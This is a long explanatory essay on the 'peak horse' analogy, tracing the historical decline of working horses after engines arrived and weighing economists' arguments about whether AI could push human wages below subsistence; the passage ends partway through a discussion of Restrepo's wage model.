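# Peak horse: will AI do to human workers what engines did to horses?

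## What does the horse analogy claim, and who made it?

The horse analogy is an argument about automation and jobs. Horses ploughed, hauled and carried throughout the age of steam, and their numbers kept growing. Then the internal combustion engine spread, and within a few decades most of their work was gone. The economist Wassily Leontief, the economic historian Gregory Clark and the video maker CGP Grey each asked whether machines that do mental work could have the same effect on people. "Peak horse" is the point when the number of horses in an economy stopped growing and began to fall for good.

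In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. An employer keeps a worker only while the worker's marginal product covers the worker's upkeep.
2. Engines did the horse's work for less, which lowered the value of anything a horse could add.
3. Once that value fell below the cost of feed and stabling, owners stopped keeping and breeding working horses.
4. People escaped because every new machine still needed a human mind to guide it.
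5. A machine that can do the guiding too, for less than a person needs to live on, could put most people where the horses were.

Marginal product is the value that one more worker, horse or machine adds to output. Suppose a carter with ten horses buys an eleventh, and the extra deliveries bring in $200 a year against $150 for hay, stable and farrier, so the carter keeps it. Then lorries arrive and the going rate for a delivery halves. The horse is as strong as ever and makes the same trips, but they now earn only $100, so the carter sells it. Upkeep is what it costs to feed, house and maintain a worker. A horse's owner pays it directly, while people pay their own out of wages. People are therefore in danger when the most an employer will offer is less than they can live on.

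Economists usually reply that fears of machines replacing workers rest on the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken assumption that there is a fixed amount of work to be done. Machines lower costs and therefore prices, so people buy more, and somebody has to produce it. In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee set out this reply and then applied it to horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, even as the telegraph and the railway spread, so an observer in the early 1900s could have accused anyone who worried about the animals' future of a "lump of equine labor fallacy". Demand for transport did grow enormously, as that observer would have expected, but engines met it instead of horses. The horse analogy therefore doesn't assume a fixed amount of work, only that a machine can do the new work as well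 as the old.

Leontief made a fairly modest claim, that a machine can in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions. The current debate is mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. The difference matters because a machine that takes over one task can make people more valuable at related tasks, and AGI may leave few of those for people to do, at least among cognitive tasks.

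### Oats, wages and votes

Leontief won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973 for input-output analysis, which traces how an economy's industries supply one another. One later account dates his horse comparison to 1966, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee date it to 1983. It was in print by September 1979, when the magazine *Challenge* published his article *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, drawn from his testimony to a congressional committee.

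Leontief uses the horses there to criticise the usual official measure of labour productivity, which divides total output by the number of workers or the hours they work. He applied the same calculation to farms that were replacing horses with tractors while the harvest stayed constant. Suppose a district produces 1,000 tonnes of grain with 100 horses, or 10 tonnes per horse. When tractors have replaced all but ten of the horses, the figure is 100 tonnes per horse. By this measure, horses have become ten times as productive and tractors become less productive with each one farmers buy, even though farmers are replacing the horses because they are worse value. Leontief saw the same effect in telephone exchanges. A million long-distance calls had required several thousand operators thirty years earlier and now required a few dozen, and the measured productivity of operators would become infinite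 when the last one left.

Rising output per worker is weak evidence that workers are secure, because it rises both when machines make people more useful and when machines make them unnecessary. Output per worker is an average, but employers decide whether to hire based on how much one more worker would add.

Leontief made his case to a wider public in *Scientific American* in September 1982. The long extracts from that essay on the blog Conversable Economist do not include the horse comparison. He wrote that machines that had displaced human muscle were giving way to machines that took over functions of the nervous system, in services as well as factories. He compared the result to Adam and Eve back in Paradise, with all goods provided and nobody earning a wage, so that everyone would starve unless somebody invented a new way to distribute income. He used the horse comparison again in April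 1983, in a short newsletter piece quoted on the same blog. He wrote that a farmer could not delay the switch to tractors by feeding his horses less, so the farmer got rid of them, and that this caused no political problem "since horses don't vote".

The fullest version is the chapter "National Perspective: The Definition of Problems and Opportunities" in the National Research Council volume *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983). According to the Cato Institute, Leontief had given the keynote at the National Academy of Engineering symposium of the same name. The blog Fabius Maximus reprinted the chapter. Arguments about the analogy still depend mostly on three of the chapter's claims.

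Leontief explained why the earlier machines had raised wages. Engines replaced human muscle but needed people to control them, and this took more mental skill as the machinery grew more intricate. Employers competed for that skill, so pay rose. Computers compete with the skill itself, so he expected the same market forces to start pushing wages down.

Leontief then rejected economists' general claim that displaced workers necessarily find other work. He thought it no more valid than claiming that horses displaced from transport and farming could necessarily have been put to other productive use. He did allow for what he called lateral shifts, in which richer consumers spend more on services and service firms hire. But he thought that computers were advancing even faster in services than elsewhere, and that the shift would have to slow once services made up most of the economy.

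Leontief's remaining claim is that wage cuts, the remedy free-market economists tend to favour, can only delay machines. He agreed that lower pay could do this, just as smaller rations of oats could have delayed the tractor. But tractors keep improving, while a ration can shrink only so far, and he called the limits for human beings narrow. This is probably the strongest part of his case because it doesn't depend on forecasting which jobs computers will take, only on machines getting cheaper while wages can't fall below some minimum.

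Leontief did not expect people to end up like horses. In 1979 he wrote that market forces would no longer shorten working hours by themselves. He continued, "But human beings are not horses; they can reason," and added that in a democracy they can vote. In the 1983 chapter he joked that if horses had been able to join the Republicans or the Democrats, Congress could have put the 20 million unemployed horses out to pasture and charged the cost to the defence budget.

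Leontief's serious proposal had two parts. The first was to share out the remaining work through shorter weeks, longer holidays, earlier retirement and more years at school. The American working week in manufacturing had already fallen from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, but then it stopped falling. Because shorter hours mean less pay, the second part was for the government to top up incomes with transfers from outside the labour market, as it already did with social security and unemployment insurance. Leontief ruled out raising hourly wages instead, because more expensive labour would lead employers to bring in machines sooner.

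This makes one criticism of Leontief look odd. Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote that he "missed a number of important differences" between people and horses, and the vote is prominent among the differences they listed. But they had just quoted his sentence about the role of horses being "first diminished and then eliminated", which comes from the same chapter in which he imagines horses voting. He had not overlooked that people can own capital, either. The 1982 essay describes an Iowa farm family whose wage income had hardly grown in fifty years but who lived far better because they owned the machines. Conversable Economist points out that this example leaves out the family's neighbours, about nine in ten of whom had left farming. The criticism is fairer about customers' wish to deal with a human being, which has no real place in his argument.

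Leontief's forecast was poor. He saw unemployment rising from one business cycle to the next, and the American rate was above 10% when his 1982 essay appeared. Conversable Economist notes that the rate has since spent several long stretches at 5.5% or below, and that the damage from technology appeared in unequal wages instead. The computers of the 1980s were far from doing most mental work, so this record counts against his timing more than against the mechanism. Leontief also exempted creative imagination, which seemed beyond machines, but AGI would by definition remove most of that exemption.

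### Why unskilled workers did not follow the horses

In *A Farewell to Alms*, a history of the world economy published in 2007, Clark (2006) describes unskilled workers as the great winners of the Industrial Revolution. The labour share, the fraction of national income paid for human work, rose in England from about 63% in the early eighteenth century to nearly 75% in recent times. An unskilled couple earned 47% of the average adult income per head in the 1770s and 57% in 2004. Clark found these gains surprising because so much of what labourers once sold was brute strength.

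Clark found little reassurance in economic theory. David Ricardo built a model in 1821 in which some kinds of machinery cause unemployment, but it assumed a fixed subsistence wage. Later economists saw that as long as firms can vary the mix of labour and machines, every type of worker has some positive marginal product, so there is some wage at which everyone could have a job. Clark objects that this theorem doesn't establish how high the wage will be, and he uses horses as his example. He wrote that there was always a wage at which every horse in England could have stayed in work, but it was too low to pay for the horse's feed, and certainly too low to pay for breeding a successor.

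Those few lines are the most exact statement of the analogy. In them, the horses disappear even under the conditions economists usually ask for, which are flexible wages, full employment in principle, and a use for every worker. They also shift the question to what jobs will pay, rather than whether there will be jobs, as newspapers tend to put it.

Clark attributes labourers' success partly to dexterity. People are very good at recognising and handling objects, and machines were still surprisingly bad at it when he wrote. Fast-food chains still paid people to assemble a completely standardised product. Some online grocers built automated warehouses to pack customers' orders, but those ventures failed, and the grocers that survived sent unskilled workers to collect items from the shelves. Clark noted the irony that computers had mastered calculus before they could do tasks that the least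 educated person does without thinking.

He also pointed to social intelligence, which he said helps firms win sales. In most modern industries, the price of a product is well above the cost of making one more unit, so each additional sale is profitable and firms will spend money to win it from a rival with a nearly identical product. A pleasant exchange with a waiter or shop assistant can decide which firm a customer chooses. Even call-centre staff who follow a computer's script earn their pay this way, by providing the human contact for a strategy someone else devised.

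The last part of Clark's answer concerns population growth. In England before industrialisation, richer people left more surviving children. Clark argued that if this pattern had continued, the population would have grown enormously while the supply of land stayed fixed. Instead, English women had nearly five births each until the 1890s but fewer than two by 2000. Lower fertility may protect wages less in future, because a smaller population supports wages when people compete for land, but helps much less when they compete with machines that factories can make in any number.

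Clark didn't treat any of this as a guarantee. He wrote that the past "is no guide to the future" and that, while computing power keeps getting cheaper, even these last scarce abilities of unskilled workers may lose their value. The workers would then have to live on the charity of their fellow citizens. Leontief was less pessimistic and expected them to vote themselves an income.

### Mechanical minds and "peak horse"

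Clark's passage about horses soon reached readers outside economic history. Philip Greenspun quoted it on his personal blog in *Will smarter computers replace humans?* (2008). Brynjolfsson and McAfee used it in their book *Race Against the Machine*, according to *Machines Replacing Humans* (2012), a review on the blog Angry Bear. A YouTube video later brought the analogy to a mass audience.

CGP Grey, who makes explanatory videos under that pen name, released the fifteen-minute *Humans Need Not Apply* on 13 August 2014. Early in the film, two horses of the early 1900s discuss technology, and one worries about the new "mechanical muscles", Grey's term for cars and other engines. Grey argues that no law of economics makes better technology produce better jobs for horses, or for people. The central claim, quoted in Mic's *A Simple Video Explains Exactly Why We All Need to Worry*, is that engines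 pushed horses out of working life and "mechanical minds will do the same to humans". Grey adds that this won't happen at once or everywhere, but soon enough and to enough people to be a serious problem.

Grey also raises the cost of upkeep in the video, in a passage that Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute highlighted. Grey says horses are out of work because there is little they can do that pays for their housing and hay, not because they are lazy. He argues that many capable people will likewise become "unemployable through no fault of their own".

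Most of the video presents evidence that the machines have already arrived. Grey shows self-driving cars, IBM's question-answering system Watson and a general-purpose factory robot called Baxter, and reveals that a program composed the background music. Fortune (2014) singled out the stock market, where bots already traded mostly with other bots and the floor of the New York exchange had largely become a set for television broadcasts. The video ends by claiming that machines could take over at least 45% of jobs, and compares this with 25% unemployment in the Great Depression. The comparison is weak because the 45% refers to jobs that machines might be able to do, not to people who would be out of work. Grey has to assume that displaced workers would find no other jobs. The horse analogy illustrates that possibility but doesn't show how likely it is.

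The video spread quickly anyway. Vice covered it on the day of release, and it had 1.5 million views by that Sunday and more than 18 million by June 2026. Within days of its release, the economist Joshua Gans replied in *The ownership of the machines* (Digitopoly, 2014), which discussed who would own the robots. Grey has since added the horses to the video's title. It was called *Automation: How Humans Became Horses* in October 2025 and *Humans Are Becoming Horses* in January 2026, and has also been titled *What Happened to Horses Is Happening to Us*.

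The phrase "peak horse" was in use by 24 September 2015, when the economist Brad DeLong put it in the heading of a blog post, Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety*, which the World Economic Forum (2015) republished the same month. DeLong complained that a new history of automation fears, by Joel Mokyr and two co-authors, had left out horses. Like Leontief, he thought people had kept their value because machines, from the potter's wheel to the jet engine, needed human brains to steer them. He asked what would happen at the margin to people who own no property once machines no longer needed that steering, and called the possibility "peak human". He wrote that he believed peak horse in America came in the 1910s.

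## What happened to working horses, and how sudden was it?

Horses lost some jobs to better transport long before the tractor, but their total number kept rising. Canals came first. Their great age in England began around 1750, and a horse towing a barge could move about fifty times as much weight as one pulling a cart, according to the essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. But cheaper transport led to far more freight, and demand for horses across the country held steady or grew.

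Railways were a more direct threat. In early 1830 twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester. A railway opened between the two cities that September, and by 1833 only one daily coach was left. In 1831 the owner of one coach service predicted "annihilation", and this was accurate for coaches that ran alongside a railway. But people and parcels still had to travel the last few miles from the station by road. The number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, which cites a 1976 article by the historian F. M. L. Thompson.

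Economists would call the railway a substitute for horses on long journeys and a complement to them on short ones, because each new line made a horse near a station more useful. Thompson compared railways without carts and carriages to "stranded whales", a line that appears in the blog post *Horse drawn society* (2008). The post also reports that in 1872 the London and South Western Railway was paying £54 17s for the kind of horse that had cost it £44 10s five years earlier, a rise of 23%. In 1923 Britain's four big railway companies still owned 18,083 horses between them, according to the LMS Society, which studies the largest of the four.

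Steam made even less difference in the fields. According to White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* (2008), the steam traction engines of the late nineteenth century weighed over 30,000 pounds, sank into wet soil and were in constant danger of exploding.

### Farm horses and town horses

Clark's figure of 3.25 million working horses in England in 1901 is very probably the number of all horses in Great Britain, working or not. He wrote that the English number peaked that year and was below two million by 1924, in a passage reproduced on The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*. But the farm census of 1901 found 843,624 English horses used for agriculture and 318,290 others, according to Vision of Britain's *Generalised Categories for Horses as reported by the Agricultural Census*, so English towns, mines and barracks would have needed to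 hold another two million. The National Army Museum's *Horse power in the First World War* gives more than 3 million for the whole of Britain in 1901, including racehorses and Shetland ponies. Clark's figure for 1924 also fits Britain, where a census that year counted 1,875,215 horses, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Fewer Horses* (1935).

The mistake doesn't affect Clark's argument about wages. However, the British totals combine two different declines. Between 1901 and 1924, the number of horses off farms fell by about 60%, while the number on farms fell by 21%. Farms in Great Britain had 1.51 million horses in 1901, according to Vision of Britain, and 1.19 million in 1924, according to Hansard, the record of Parliament. Subtracting these from the totals leaves about 1.7 million horses off farms in 1901 and 0.7 million in 1924. In 1910 the London General Omnibus Company was getting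 rid of 60 horses a week, and Commercial Motor's *London's 110,000 Horses* forecast that only some 26,000 horses would remain in the capital by the end of 1915.

American towns lost their horses before farms did. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), a study of how the tractor spread, cites estimates that the number of horses off farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925. The combined number of horses and mules on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918.

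Popular accounts often quote the farm figures as if they covered every animal. For example, Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry* puts the peak of the whole equine population in 1920, at just over 25 million. Many accounts also say "horses" when they mean horses and mules, and mules made up about a fifth of the farm total. The census figures in the US Department of Agriculture's *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925) come to 23.0 million in 1910 and 21.5 million in 1920 when town horses are included and mules are left out. DeLong dates peak horse in America to the 1910s, which is consistent with both counts.

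The table covers farms only. The figures up to 1950 come from USDA's *Farm Power and Farm Machines* (1953), and those for 1960 from Olmstead and Rhode.

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Change over the decade | Tractors on US farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 24.2 million | | 1,000 |
| 1920 | 25.7 million | +6% | 246,000 |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | −26% | 920,000 |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | −24% | 1.5 million |
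| 1950 | 7.8 million | −46% | 3.6 million |
| 1960 | under 3 million | −61% or more | over 4.5 million |

### Why cheaper hay did not save the horse

The first tractors could do only part of a horse's work. Ploughing took about 60% of the power a wheat farm needed in a year, according to White, and many farmers kept one or two extra horses just for ploughing. A tractor like the Fordson, which Henry Ford began selling during the First World War, ploughed very well and could replace those extra horses. But its heavy steel wheels and low clearance made it useless for weeding between rows of growing maize or cotton, so the farmer still needed a team of horses.

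Manufacturers removed these limits one at a time. International Harvester added a shaft that let the engine power the implement the tractor was pulling, and in the mid-1920s it introduced the Farmall, which stood high enough to pass over growing crops. Rubber tyres arrived in 1932 and made tractors good at hauling. Olmstead and Rhode judge that by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses.

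Until then, many farms used both horses and tractors. In 1940, 53% of American farms had horses or mules and no tractor, 19% had both, and under 5% had a tractor and no animals. In *Horses on Farms Today*, Evans (1951) gave practical reasons for using both in England and Wales. A tractor could do only one job at a time, while two horses could pull two carts at harvest. Horses could also work on wet ground that a tractor would damage. The number of working farm horses in England and Wales fell from nearly a million in 1910 to 549,000 in 1939, but Evans attributed most of the decline to lorries and to farmers ploughing less land. There were fewer than 20,000 tractors in England and Wales in 1930.

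Falling prices also helped horses compete with tractors for a while. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, partly because tractors raised farm output and so lowered crop prices. By 1925 a grown horse cost less than half what it had in 1915, after inflation. In the states around Tennessee and Alabama, horse prices halved between 1920 and 1925 even though barely 1% of farms there had a tractor. The market was national, and northern farms and cities were selling off their horses. Olmstead and Rhode found that Caterpillar tractor dealers in California shipped trade-in horses to the South to keep them off the local market.

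A reader of *Learning (more) from horse employment history* asked why a horse was no longer worth keeping in 1930, when it could plough as much as in 1910 and cost half as much to feed. The author replied that the other costs of a horse, such as shelter, vets and the farmer's time, had not fallen with the price of hay.

The farmer's time was probably the largest of these. According to USDA estimates cited by Olmstead and Rhode, American farmers spent 792 million hours caring for horses and mules in 1944, or about 63 hours per animal. By then, compared with the years around 1920, tractors were saving them 940 million hours a year on fieldwork and 760 million on animal care, so nearly half of the labour saved came from looking after fewer animals.

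A horse also took up the time of whoever drove it. As an invented example, suppose a farmhand earns $3 a day and can plough two acres with a team or eight with a tractor. Wages come to $1.50 an acre with the team and about 38 cents with the tractor. If the team eats $1 of feed a day, halving the price of feed saves 25 cents an acre. Changing to the tractor saves about $1.12 an acre in wages, which can go towards fuel and the machine. A real comparison made in the South in 1943 found that tractors cut operating costs by up to half for some jobs (Csorba, 1959, *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*).

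Land is a weaker explanation for the decline in horses. Each farm horse needed about three acres of cropland for its feed, and between 1880 and 1920 work animals on farms ate the produce of about 22% of America's harvested cropland. But a farmer who stopped growing hay for horses gave up a crop that now sold for half as much. The price of feed already includes most of the cost of the land, so adding the two would count most of the land cost twice.

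### Farmers stopped breeding horses first

In 1920, 3.6% of American farms had a tractor, rising to 23% in 1940 and 72% in 1959. Olmstead and Rhode argue that the change was less gradual than these figures suggest, because horses live a long time and a farmer who had decided never to buy another might keep his present one for ten years. They looked instead at new investment, and found that by the mid-1920s horses generally made up only 15% to 30% of the horsepower added to farms each year, although animals still supplied 60% of the total in 1930.

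Breeders reacted fastest. Olmstead and Rhode compared the price of a grown horse with the cost of raising one. When the ratio is below one, it is cheaper to buy a grown horse than to raise a foal. They found that a lasting 10% drop in the ratio reduced the number of foals per horse by roughly 7% to 9%. In six important breeding states, the number of registered stallions and jacks (the male donkeys that sire mules) typically fell by more than two-thirds in the decade to the mid-1920s. By 1931 the USDA was warning that farmers were raising only half of the 1.3 million foals needed each year to keep numbers level.

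Between 1921 and 1925, the number of horses at work on farms in England and Wales fell by 6%, but the number of young unbroken horses, counted together with stallions, fell by 40%, according to the official report *The agricultural output of England and Wales 1925*.

Slaughter played a small part at first. Csorba found that the number of animals killed in federally inspected plants equaled 6% of the number that "disappeared" from farms in 1940, a share that peaked at 49% in 1956. Olmstead and Rhode attribute the low early figure partly to farmers' affection for their old horses, which many kept after buying a tractor.

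Even 6% is probably too high. Csorba's "disappeared" column is only the net fall in the total from one January to the next, so it leaves out deaths that were offset by new foals. In January 1940 there were about 750,000 foals under a year old, so more than a million older animals must have died or left farms in the previous year. Inspected plants killed about 19,000 in 1940, or under 2% of that number, though their records may not cover all slaughter. Most of the early decline came from horses growing old without being replaced. The average age of American work animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935.

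### Was the change as sudden as Andy Jones says?

Andy Jones's short essay *Horses*, published in December 2025, describes a much faster decline. Jones was one of the first researchers at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He says engines improved steadily, by about 20% a decade for two hundred years, but became equivalent to horses suddenly, and that 90% of American horses then disappeared between 1930 and 1950.

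USDA's farm series doesn't support a 90% decline. It shows the number of horses and mules falling from 19.1 million in 1930 to 7.8 million in 1950, a drop of 59%. The human population grew from about 123 million to 151 million, so the number of horses and mules per person fell by 67%. Town horses can't explain the gap, because so few were left by 1930. Even from 1920 to 1950, the total fell by only 70%.

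Jones's figures do roughly match the fall in horses and mules per person, which was 89% between 1930 and 1960. He also says that 93% of the 25 million horses of 1920 had disappeared "not very long after". The number of horses and mules per person fell by about 93% between 1920 and 1960, while the number of animals fell by about 88%. The decline on farms therefore took four decades, twice as long as he suggests.

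The tractor also did not match the horse all at once, since it took over ploughing, weeding and hauling at different times. Jones's description fits the towns better. The number of horses off farms fell by 89% between 1910 and 1925, with most of the fall in the last five years. A likely reason is that most town horses did one kind of work, pulling loads along a road, so one good type of machine could replace nearly all of them.

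Jones draws a parallel with chess computers. He says they improved by 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, and that a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90% ten years later. A player rated d points above an opponent should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points, so a 90% score corresponds to a lead of about 382 points. At 50 points a year, going from 382 ahead to 382 behind takes about fifteen years. After ten years the grandmaster would still be scoring about 34%. Jones is right, though, that steady progress can turn a comfortable lead into a heavy deficit fairly quickly.

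Jones's strongest evidence comes from his own job. In 2024, he and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 technical questions a month from new employees. That December, Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, Jones was getting 80% fewer questions, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month. He estimates that Claude costs a thousandth as much as he does.

Cheaper answers greatly increased demand, and Claude met the increase, as lorries had done in transport. But answering questions was only part of Jones's job, so his experience is closer to that of the Liverpool coach horses, which lost one route while demand for horses elsewhere kept growing. Anthropic's staff probably also started using Claude earlier than most people. Jones hopes people will get the two decades he believes horses had, but expects them to get much less.

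### Horses kept for pleasure

American horse numbers reached their lowest point in the 1970s and then slowly recovered. Farms had 3.7 million horses, ponies, mules and donkeys in 2002, up 19% in five years, according to Kentucky Equine Research. That count leaves out animals on properties that don't qualify as farms. A wider USDA survey found 5.3 million in January 1999, and the American Horse Council Foundation estimated 9.2 million horses in 2003. These figures differ partly because the survey methods did, but even the highest is about a third of the number of horses and mules on farms in 1918. Olmstead and Rhode note that people kept almost all the animals in the 1999 survey for recreation.

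Britain has far fewer horses than it did in 1901. In *Changes through the ages*, a June article for the magazine Horse & Hound, Austen (2024) put the number in the United Kingdom at well under a million, kept purely for leisure and sport.

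## Does comparative advantage protect people when it did not protect horses?

Economists often answer the horse analogy with comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if doing it means giving up less other output than it would for anyone else, even if the worker is worse at every task. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, call it "nonsensical" to suppose that robots could have a comparative advantage in everything. They are right, almost by definition. A machine that spends an hour on one job can't spend it on another, so it makes sense to leave people the jobs where the machine's lead is smallest. They conclude that "most workers will still have useful tasks to perform" even after robots become considerably more capable.

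Brad DeLong criticised this paper for leaving out horses. Writing for Equitable Growth, he replaced "workers" with "horses" in that sentence and got a forecast that someone could have made a century earlier and that would have been wrong. He added that, by the usual argument that cheaper goods create new demand, horses should also have been guaranteed their oats and grooming.

Mokyr and colleagues concede part of this, seeing a "distinct possibility" that some classes of workers will need their wages topped up through redistribution. Clark's question of what the remaining tasks will pay is still open.

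### A horse beside a tractor

*Learning (more) from horse employment history* uses invented numbers to show how a useful horse can still be a bad investment. In a day, a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but ploughing an acre with it means forgoing 10 ton-miles of haulage, compared with only 5 for the horse, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

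Suppose a farmer has one tractor and one horse, must plough 3 acres a day, and can sell any hauling done in the remaining time. If the tractor does all the ploughing, it has time to haul 20 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs one of the acres, the tractor can haul 30. Keeping the horse therefore adds 10 ton-miles, twice what the horse could haul if it did that instead of ploughing. But if those 10 ton-miles sell for less than the horse's upkeep, the farmer is better off getting rid of the horse.

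The price of a horse depends on how easily people can get tractors instead. Josh Hendrickson's *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?* (2026) restates the economists' objection with two growers. Betty can grow 10 carrots or 5 bananas, and Adam can grow 8 carrots or 2 bananas. Betty is better at both, but she gives up half a banana for each carrot she grows and Adam gives up only a quarter, so Adam should grow carrots. The example works because there is only one Betty, whereas farmers could always order another tractor.

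Supply is elastic when producers can expand it quickly with little or no increase in unit cost. Suppose anyone can hire a tractor for k dollars a day. Ploughing an acre by tractor then costs k/5, so nobody will pay more than that for a horse to do it. Hauling by tractor costs k/50 per ton-mile, so a horse's daily 5 ton-miles are worth k/10. Ploughing is still the horse's best use, worth k/5 a day. In the table, the horse costs $1.50 a day to keep.

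| Tractor hire per day | Horse's day of ploughing | Horse's day of hauling | Owner's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $4.00 | $2.00 | Keep the horse to plough |
| $10 | $2.00 | $1.00 | Keep the horse to plough |
| $5 | $1.00 | $0.50 | Sell the horse |

The horse has the same comparative advantage in every row. Comparative advantage determines which task a horse should do if the farmer keeps one, but not whether the value of that work covers the horse's upkeep.

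Cheaper tractors can also lower a horse's upkeep, and if the upkeep fell as fast as k, the horse would keep its job. Real horses got only part of that benefit, because the price of hay halved but the farmer's time stayed expensive.

### The 2025 exchange over AGI

Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, treats each AI as one more worker. His AGI can do physical work as well as cognitive work, and also any task that somebody invents later. He models it as a perfect substitute for labour, meaning an input that replaces another at the same rate in every task. Output is

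Y = A L^a K^b

where L is the number of workers, human or artificial, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market the wage equals the marginal product of labour, which is a A L^(a−1) K^b. Because a is less than 1, adding workers lowers the wage unless something else grows too. For example, with a = 2/3 and b = 1/3, multiplying the workforce by eight while capital stays the same halves the wage. If capital also grows eightfold, the wage returns to where it started. Barnett thinks capital could lag behind, because the world's computing power doubles every few years and nobody could double the American railway network that fast.

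His long-run argument depends on inputs that investment can't expand, such as land. With such inputs, a and b add up to less than 1, and wages fall even if capital grows as fast as the number of workers. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, a thousandfold increase in both workers and capital halves the wage. Better technology could offset this, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years. But he doesn't think technology can improve forever. Growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

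Barnett also explains why wages could fall lower than they ever did in poor farming societies. When people compete only with other people, hunger eventually reduces the number of workers, and wages recover to subsistence. AIs need electricity instead of food, so their owners could keep adding them even when wages are too low to feed a person. He guesses that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100, but these estimates don't come from the model. He doesn't expect people to starve, because they could have other income. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) develops this point.

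In *What About The Horses?*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) replied two weeks later that AI is not a perfect substitute for people. If it were, an AI that did the work of ten software engineers would also have to do the work of ten mechanics and ten piano teachers. Even people with and without degrees are far from perfect substitutes. The elasticity of substitution between them, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is just under 2, while for perfect substitutes it is infinite. When machines and people have different strengths, more machines allow more specialisation, and each person can produce more. Tabarrok thinks horses did not benefit in this way because engines were better than them by about the same margin at every task.

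The historical record doesn't support him on horses. Farm horse numbers were already falling when tractors still couldn't weed a growing crop, which made them poor substitutes for part of the horse's work. The tractor in the table isn't a perfect substitute either, because it is five times as good as a horse at ploughing but ten times as good at hauling. It still replaces the horse once tractors are cheap enough.

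Tabarrok's critics make the same point about AI. A person takes about twenty years to raise and educate, while a company with spare chips can start another copy of an AI almost immediately. If AI is even slightly cheaper for a job, companies can keep adding copies until they have filled every opening. One commenter on Tabarrok's earlier post, *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, replied that comparative advantage alone "doesn't mean you get to eat".

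Tabarrok accepts that producing more doesn't guarantee higher pay, because the price of what people make could fall faster than their output rises. He points out that wages have risen for two centuries even though each worker competed with a growing number of other workers, who were perfect substitutes. That comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because those other workers also had to earn enough to eat. His better argument is that people, unlike horses, can use new technology. Farmers can drive tractors, for example, and they still earn a living although food has become far cheaper.

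### Is computing power scarce enough?

An AI is easy to copy, but each copy needs chips to run on. Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that this limit could preserve well-paid human work even if AI becomes better at everything, because human brains don't use any computing power. Suppose an AI can produce $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor, but the same computing power could produce $2,000 an hour in electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 an hour. Using the AI as a doctor would gain $1,000 and lose $2,000, so the human keeps the job despite being only a fifth as productive.

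The example assumes that nobody can add computing power for less than $2,000. If another unit rents for $50, a clinic can have its AI doctor without taking one away from engineering, and the human's hour is worth only $10, by the same k/5 calculation as for the plough horse. Smith answers that a society made rich by AI will keep finding valuable uses for it, and that this demand will keep the price of computing power up. He also cites Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years.

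Recent figures from the research group Epoch AI partly support both sides. Its *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million AI agents at once on the most advanced models. That is few compared with a world workforce of more than three billion, even if the agents run nonstop. But the same chips could run billions of agents on efficient open models, and the cost of any given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. At that rate, a task that costs $1,300 in AI today would cost less than $8 in two years. The newest models may well stay scarce, as Smith expects, but older and cheaper ones could still take the ordinary work that he expects the best models to leave for people.

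When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had only called this outcome possible. He now puts more weight on the danger that AI will use up the land and energy people need, and he favours some legal limit on data centres. He thinks horses lost out because they took up urban land and human time that had other uses.

In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, Luis Garicano (2025) finds that AI would do to workers what engines did to horses only if three conditions all hold. AI must work without a person's help, there must be more computing power than well-defined problems to use it on, and defining a new problem must cost more than AI can earn by solving it. Suppose an AI earns 80 cents on an average problem, and turning a vague need into a task it can attempt costs 30 cents. Firms will then keep creating tasks until computing power is scarce again and rents for the remaining 50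 cents. If creating a task costs 80 cents or more, firms stop creating them, computing power becomes free, and everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job.

Garicano uses radiology as his example of AI that still needs a person. By 2017 some image-reading models had beaten radiologists on certain tests, but in 2025 demand and pay for radiologists were at record highs, partly because liability rules keep a person involved. But his result is only that wages stay above zero, which would not have been enough for horses, because their earnings had to cover their feed.

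Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) examines what happens to pay, assuming that AI can do any job with enough computing power and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. If AI specialised in some essential tasks and left the rest to people, as comparative advantage seems to recommend, AI's tasks would keep expanding while the human ones stayed the same size and held back the whole economy. It is therefore more productive to use AI for all the essential tasks, even those where people have a comparative advantage. The cost of doing a task with AI then sets the price of human work, just as the cost of hiring a tractor set the price of a horse's work.

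In Restrepo's model, a worker whose job AI also does earns the value of the computing power that they save:

wage = (computing power needed to replicate the work) × (output from one more unit of computing power)

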